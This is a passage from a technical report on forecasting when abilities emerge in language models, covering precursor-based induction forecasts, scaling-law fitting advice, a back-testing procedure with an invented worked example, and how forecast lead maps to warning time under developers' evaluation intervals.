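Dong's forecasts, described earlier, had a median error of 5% and used a similar ratio. In the five Pythia models used for fitting, induction began at about 1.24 times the step at which the precursor formed. All six forecasts made with this ratio fell within the 25% error band set in advance.

The band was too wide to be a demanding test. If the ratio is 1.24, predicting that induction begins at the same moment as the precursor gives an error of only 19%, which also counts as a success. The median error of 5% is better evidence, but there are two problems with it:

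- Five of the six models are versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed, and the sixth is a larger Pythia. Induction appears at about the same step throughout the series, so a forecaster who ignored the precursor and predicted that step might have done as well. The comparison with randomly chosen heads does not test this.
- Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, where induction usually appears. Dong estimated the onsets by interpolating between checkpoints, so an error of 5% is much finer than the data.

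OLMo-1B provides a more independent check, with a ratio of 1.244. Howe's runs give about 1.19, but this close agreement depends partly on the chosen thresholds. Howe's alarm triggers at a precursor score of 0.10, while Dong's onset is at 0.5, and a lower threshold gives an earlier alarm and a longer lead.

Dong also made forecasts from a single reading of the precursor at step 512, with a median error of 12.8%, which lengthens the lead to at most about 2×. The lead might be longer for an ability that emerges later. In the two largest models, the few-shot skill in the earlier table appeared about five times later than induction, so induction could serve as its precursor. But the delay was at least twelvefold in the 160-million-parameter model, and in the smallest model induction formed but the skill never appeared.

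The timing also depends on the training text. When Dong continued training the 70-million-parameter Pythia on mixtures with at most 26% repeated passages, none of 12 runs developed induction, but four of five did at 28%. Larger batches of the mixtures with less repetition did not help, so a forecast made on one mixture may fail on another regardless of compute.

### How far to trust the two preprints

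Howe's paper, like Dong's, has a single author with no institution listed, and neither mentions peer review. Howe ran everything on one consumer graphics card, and the main experiments use models with only two layers. Howe registered the predictions in their own public repository rather than with a third party. But Howe reports many predictions that failed, including a different warning signal that looked excellent in validation and then gave false alarms on new runs.

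The need for a known precursor limits both methods more than their scale does. Dong proposes finding precursors for other abilities by removing attention heads one at a time just after an ability appears, noting which are essential, and checking which of those formed first. The procedure recovered known mechanisms in 10 of 11 trials. But it needs a model that already has the ability, so it could only help predict when later models will acquire it.

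### Is some emergence unpredictable in principle?

*Phase Transitions in Attention* calls the abrupt start of copying in ordinary attention "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities." In its theory, the copying head can settle into one of two patterns, attending equally to everything or attending only to the previous token. The first pattern is better when there is little training data. At a critical amount, around 300 sequences in the experiments, the second becomes better and the head switches to it. The first pattern remains stable until then, so there is no gradual change before the switch.

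Dong calls the induction forecasts a direct counterexample, but the theory is about the previous-token head, which Dong and Howe use to predict what comes next. That head could form without warning and still be a sign that induction will follow. The theory also compares fully trained networks that saw different amounts of data, rather than following one network through training. And because the critical amount can be calculated from the theory, the switch is unpredictable only to someone who watches the network without a theory of it. Howe cites work by Aoyama and Wilcox that likewise predicts when induction will form from the batch size, context length and text statistics. Such a forecast needs no precursor, but it is the same for every seed.

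Chance also limits how accurately emergence can be forecast. Dong trained a small network with 60 random seeds under each of several conditions. In the easiest condition, the standard deviation of the onset times was 7% of their mean. In the hardest, after an initial delay, the wait was close to memoryless: the chance of learning the task in the next step hardly depended on how long the network had already trained. If a wait is purely memoryless, even a forecaster who knows the exact rate can predict it to within a factor of two at most 47% of the time. No cutoff would then be sufficient at the 90% level unless some precursor narrowed the range of likely onset times.

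Onset varied far less across Howe's 30 seeds, with the latest only 1.31 times the earliest. A forecaster who can tolerate a factor-of-two error could ignore the seed in that setting. The spread evidently depends on the task and training conditions, and researchers can rarely afford enough runs of a large model to measure it directly.

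## How should a forecaster choose and test a cutoff?

There is no accepted standard for choosing the cutoff in a forecast of emergence. The closest published guidance concerns scaling laws for loss. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far researchers can extrapolate them. They call forecasting the appearance of new abilities an open question. A forecaster therefore has to build a procedure from that guidance and the experiments on emergence, then test it on abilities whose thresholds are known.

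### Published advice on fitting scaling laws

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training records from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Their main advice is as follows:

- Use at least five models, which can be small.
- Include checkpoints from throughout training, but drop the first 10 billion tokens. For some series, including OPT and Pythia, this cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.
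- Train the largest model the budget allows, but don't rely on it alone. Small Pythia models predicted the loss of one 34 times larger reasonably well, while adding a larger model sometimes made a forecast worse because that model happened to be unusual. Cross-validation did not reveal which models were unusual.

Choshen and colleagues consider 4% the best error a forecaster can typically expect, partly because retraining a model with a different seed can change its loss by up to 3.5%. They say errors of up to 20% can still help developers choose between designs. A forecast of emergence needs to be much more accurate, because with the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 4% error in loss puts the compute estimate off by a factor of about 2.2, and a 20% error puts it off by a factor of almost 40. An error of 20% is also no better than assuming that the large model will only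 match the best small one, which gave Choshen and colleagues an average error of 18%.

*(Mis)Fitting* shows that a fit can depend heavily on its largest models. When the researchers removed every model above about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of training tokens to parameters shifted substantially. They recommend fitting few constants at a time and starting the fitting program from many different values, since it often settles near where it started. They also warn that taking logarithms exaggerates errors in small values, a problem Krajewski and colleagues had with scores near chance. Most of the papers they surveyed did not meaningfully validate their scaling laws.

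Studies disagree about whether to use intermediate checkpoints and how to set the learning rate. Choshen and colleagues found that intermediate checkpoints greatly improved their fits, while *(Mis)Fitting* found the benefit unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting* also reports more stable fits with a fixed learning rate than with one tuned for each model, but Lourie and colleagues found that thorough tuning mattered more than anything else in their small-model experiments. A likely reason, which *(Mis)Fitting* suggests for its own result, is that partial tuning adds noise by leaving some models closer to their best settings than others.

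Even well-tuned small models can predict loss only up to a limited scale. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss at 268 million. At larger sizes, laws fitted to independent samples of runs diverged because they gave different estimates of the loss that remains at any scale. Lourie and colleagues recommend training models at a few widely separated sizes, with two for fitting and one for validation. That suits a smooth loss curve, but a forecaster looking for the start of a rise in performance also needs several models just below the cutoff.

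### Choosing runs on a budget

Recent work treats the choice of training runs as a problem in its own right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, propose a method that chooses one run at a time:

1. Fit the scaling law from many starting values and keep several different fits that match the data well.
2. For each run that could come next, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty about the large models of interest.
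3. Divide that benefit by the cost of the run raised to a power (0.4 in the experiments), so that cheap runs get some preference.
4. Carry out the best run, refit and repeat.

They tested this on 65 scaling laws in eight groups, using 10% of the total training budget for six groups and 50% for the other two. The selected runs gave an average R² of 0.79 on the large models, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Fitting to the half of the runs that used the least compute gave only 0.32, and fitting to the half that used the most gave 0.61. Using all the runs gave about 0.71, less than the selected runs, because fitting the small models can make an imperfect formula less accurate at large scale. The V-optimality criterion that Ruan and colleagues used to choose models gave about 0.77.

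*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) also divides a fixed budget among training runs, concentrating on models likely to have the lowest loss for their compute. It assumes a compute range chosen in advance, so it mainly addresses the compute needed to fit a scaling law within that range.

Neither method solves the problem of flat scores. *Spend Less, Fit Better* warns that its method may be less reliable when an abrupt change is neither visible in the small runs nor represented in the chosen formula. Another run that scores at chance adds almost no information, however little compute it uses, and a run large enough to show the rise would raise the cutoff. The forecaster still needs a second signal, such as scores after fine-tuning.

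### A procedure for testing the cutoff

The following procedure combines this advice with the lessons of the emergence experiments:

1. **Define the onset.** Use a fixed rule instead of judging a graph by eye. For example, the onset could be the lowest compute at which the average score is five points above chance and stays there at the next size. The test must be large enough to detect such a rise, and the models should be spaced more closely than the tolerance.
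2. **Set the requirements.** Choose the tolerance ε, the acceptable error probability α and the lead that the users of the forecast need.
3. **Fix the method.** *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) separates a fit into the formula, the measure of error and the fitting algorithm. Record all three, along with the rule for including models, before looking at any results.
4. **Back-test on past tasks.** Hide every model above the cutoff, make the forecast, then lower the cutoff in steps and repeat. The hidden models must not influence any part of the forecast, including how it sorts questions by difficulty or chooses the degree of a curve.
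5. **Check stability.** Repeat the forecast with other reasonable curve forms, with different random seeds and, as Wu and Lo advise, with other methods.
6. **Check the intervals.** Count how often the stated 90% intervals contain the true threshold. If they miss too often, widen them using some of the tasks and test the wider intervals on the rest.
7. **Forecast the new task.** Use the highest cutoff available and add a margin based on the errors in the back-test.

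Choshen and colleagues recommend training models of different sizes rather than retraining one size with several seeds, since every extra size also helps to fit the scaling law. But in emergence forecasting, a model may stay at chance because it is too small or because it had an unlucky seed. Training at least one size near the cutoff with several seeds helps to distinguish these causes, although this may be too expensive for large models.

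The stability check can show that a forecasting method has no skill even when nobody knows the true threshold. For example, a rule that always predicts twice the cutoff will predict a lower threshold whenever the cutoff is lowered. A method that uses real information about the threshold should predict about the same value from both cutoffs. Agreement between the two predictions is weaker evidence, as it was for the variants of Wu and Lo's method.

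The number of past tasks limits how much confidence a back-test can support. To show with 95% confidence that a method succeeds at least 90% of the time, a forecaster needs 29 independent tasks with no failures, or 46 with one. Snell and colleagues used four tasks, and Wu and Lo used three. Results on similar tasks with the same models are not independent, so the number needed is probably higher.

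### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster needs a lead of 2.5×, with a tolerance of ε = 0.2 (a factor of about 1.6) and a success rate of 90%. The table shows invented results for five past tasks. Each error is the base-10 log of the predicted threshold minus that of the true one, so a positive error means the forecast was too late. The last column shows a rule with no skill, which always predicts a threshold at 1.6 times the cutoff.

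| Lead | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| 1.6× | +0.05 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.12 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2.5× | −0.04 | −0.13 | +0.09 | +0.26 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 4× | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.15 | +0.13 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| 6.3× | +0.31 | −0.45 | +0.18 | +0.52 | −0.38 | −0.60 |

The method works on tasks A, B and E up to a lead of 4×, and on task C up to at least 6.3×. On task D it fails at 2.5× and succeeds again at 4×. That later success doesn't count under the definition of a sufficient cutoff, so the lead on task D is 1.6×.

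The method is more accurate than the rule that ignores the scores. At a lead of 4×, its errors are all below 0.2, compared with 0.4 for that rule. But it does not meet the forecaster's requirement, because it succeeds on only four of five tasks at 2.5×. With so few tasks, its true success rate at that lead could be as low as 34%. Even at 1.6×, where all five forecasts succeed, the true rate could be as low as 55%.

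Suppose the forecaster applies the method to a new task with a cutoff of 10^24 FLOP, and the method predicts a threshold of 2.3 × 10^24. A second forecast from a cutoff of 6.3 × 10^23 gives 2.0 × 10^24, so the prediction is fairly stable. The forecaster doesn't know the true lead, but the predicted lead of 2.3× exceeds the 1.6× that worked on every past task, so the forecast is provisional.

A margin makes the prediction safer to use. At leads up to 4×, the worst late forecast in the table put emergence at 1.8 times the actual compute, an error of 0.26 orders of magnitude. Dividing the new prediction by 1.8 gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the forecaster should prepare for the ability to appear with only 1.3 times the compute of the current largest model. The margin would need to be larger if other curve forms disagreed, or if the new task were unlike the five past ones.

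### What past tasks can hide

A back-test that includes only abilities known to have emerged, like Wu and Lo's three tests, cannot measure how often a method raises false alarms. This problem grows when a forecaster monitors many abilities. Suppose 10 out of 100 abilities will emerge within the next fourfold increase in compute, and a method detects nine of them but also gives false alarms for 20% of the other 90. Then 18 of its 27 alarms are false.

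Forecasters can measure false alarms by adding tasks on which even the largest tested models still score at chance. The thresholds for these tasks are unknown, but any forecast that puts one below the compute used to train those models is wrong. Forecasters can also use cutoffs far below the known thresholds of past tasks, or run the method on a test with randomly reassigned answers, where it should not find an approaching ability. Howe's trials with networks that could not develop induction served a similar purpose.

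The tasks in back-tests also tend to be easier than the ones that matter most. A back-test can include a task only after some model has passed the task's threshold, so the hardest tasks are missing. Many past tasks are multiple-choice tests or short problems, while a new task may require an agent to carry out a long plan. Scores on the new task may also scale differently, since Lourie and colleagues found that even small changes to an experiment can alter how scores scale.

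A forecaster can order the past tasks by threshold, choose the method's settings on the lower ones and test it on the higher ones. If errors grow with the threshold, the forecaster should expect still larger errors on the new task. It also helps to include past tasks that have the same answer format and chance of guessing correctly as the new task, and a similar number of steps. If no such task exists, the back-test does not support a precise margin.

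Publishing predictions before the larger models exist takes longer than a back-test, but it prevents forecasters from adjusting their method to fit the results. OpenAI did this when it registered its GPT-4 forecasts before training had finished. Forecasters should also publish predictions that an ability will not appear, because otherwise the record will again contain only successes.

### How much lead is enough?

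The lead a forecaster needs depends on how long people will take to act on the warning. If training compute grows by a factor of g per year, a warning of t years requires a lead of g^t. The fivefold annual growth given earlier matches a September 2025 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. At that rate, the leads Snell and colleagues reported give 5 to 11 months of warning. The 1.3× lead that remains for GSM8K under the stricter count gives only about 2 months.

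The table reverses the calculation and gives the lead needed for a chosen amount of warning. Its last column also includes the algorithmic gains of two to six times per year given earlier.

| Warning needed | Lead from compute growth alone | Lead with algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5× | 1.8× to 2.3× |
| 6 months | 2.2× | 3.2× to 5.5× |
| 12 months | 5× | 10× to 30× |

These figures assume that the fit set includes a model at the frontier. Researchers whose largest model used a tenth of the frontier model's compute need ten times the lead for the same warning. The averages can also mislead a developer planning one large jump. If its next model will use eight times the compute of its last one, it needs an eightfold lead to know beforehand which abilities will appear, regardless of the industry's growth rate.

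A developer can instead use forecasts to cover the gaps between evaluations. If it evaluates its models after every fourfold increase in compute, an ability could appear just after one evaluation and go undetected until the next. With a method that has a reliable lead of 4×, the developer could judge at each evaluation whether an ability is likely to appear before the next one. To allow for a twofold error, it should prepare whenever the predicted threshold is within eight times current compute, although some of these warnings will be early.

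Early versions of three developers' safety frameworks set evaluation intervals in effective compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as well as added compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for evaluations at every twofold increase, and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for every sixfold increase. At the combined growth rates in the table, these intervals correspond to roughly 2 to 4, 5 to 7 and 6 to 9 months respectively. A method with a lead of 1.9× would not cover even the shortest interval, the twofold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to evaluate every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. All three companies have since replaced these versions of their frameworks.

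### Is pretraining compute still the right measure?

Developers now also use substantial compute for reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Two models with the same pretraining compute can therefore have very different abilities. A FLOP used for RL may improve a given ability much more, or much less, than one used for pretraining, so adding the two kinds of compute doesn't solve this problem.

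Researchers have begun to extrapolate the returns from RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate as a sigmoid in the logarithm of RL compute. One common form is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain has appeared, and B sets the steepness. This is the same S-shape as the sigmoid used earlier for pretraining, so scores from far below C_mid again cannot separate the ceiling from the midpoint.

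For example, with B = 1, suppose one model can gain at most 30 points and has C_mid = 10, while another can gain at most 60 and has C_mid = 20. Up to C = 2, their gains differ by less than half a point. At C = 100, the first has gained 27 points and the second 50.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that its RL runs were too short to determine the ceiling well, so it fitted only the local slope. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute both fitted the observed scores well. Later evaluations showed which curve extrapolated better, but the result varied by training run and test. The average over five tests was also smoother than some of the individual scores, so a good forecast of the average would not guarantee a good forecast of any one ability.

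*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results on mathematics. The first 30% of each run's training steps closely predicted the rest, an extrapolation of about 3.3×. The researchers also fitted a formula to models with up to 32 billion parameters and extended it to one with 72 billion. But they had to calibrate two constants for the larger model, so the forecast did not rely only on smaller ones.

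None of these results measures how far ahead of an emergence threshold a forecast can be made. The formula starts from the model's existing pass rate, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* normally excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours of each run from its fits. An ability could emerge during those hours. If training rewards only correct answers and the model never produces one, RL has no success to reinforce, and a short trial on a small model may show no improvement.

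Pretraining compute still works as a measure if the models in the fit set and the models being forecast all go through the same kind and relative amount of RL. Otherwise, a forecast that is correct for pretrained models can be too late for models trained with RL. Suppose an ability appears at 10^25 FLOP of pretraining without RL, but at 4 × 10^24 with it. A forecaster who tests only pretrained models will predict 2.5 times the pretraining compute needed with RL, which makes the forecast almost seven months late at the growth rate above.

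Forecasters should therefore record pretraining and RL compute separately and treat the threshold as a boundary that depends on both. They can estimate part of that boundary by applying several amounts of RL to models of different sizes, as Snell and colleagues did with fine-tuning. A back-test would withhold both the larger models and the longer RL runs, since a forecaster predicting a new ability would have neither.
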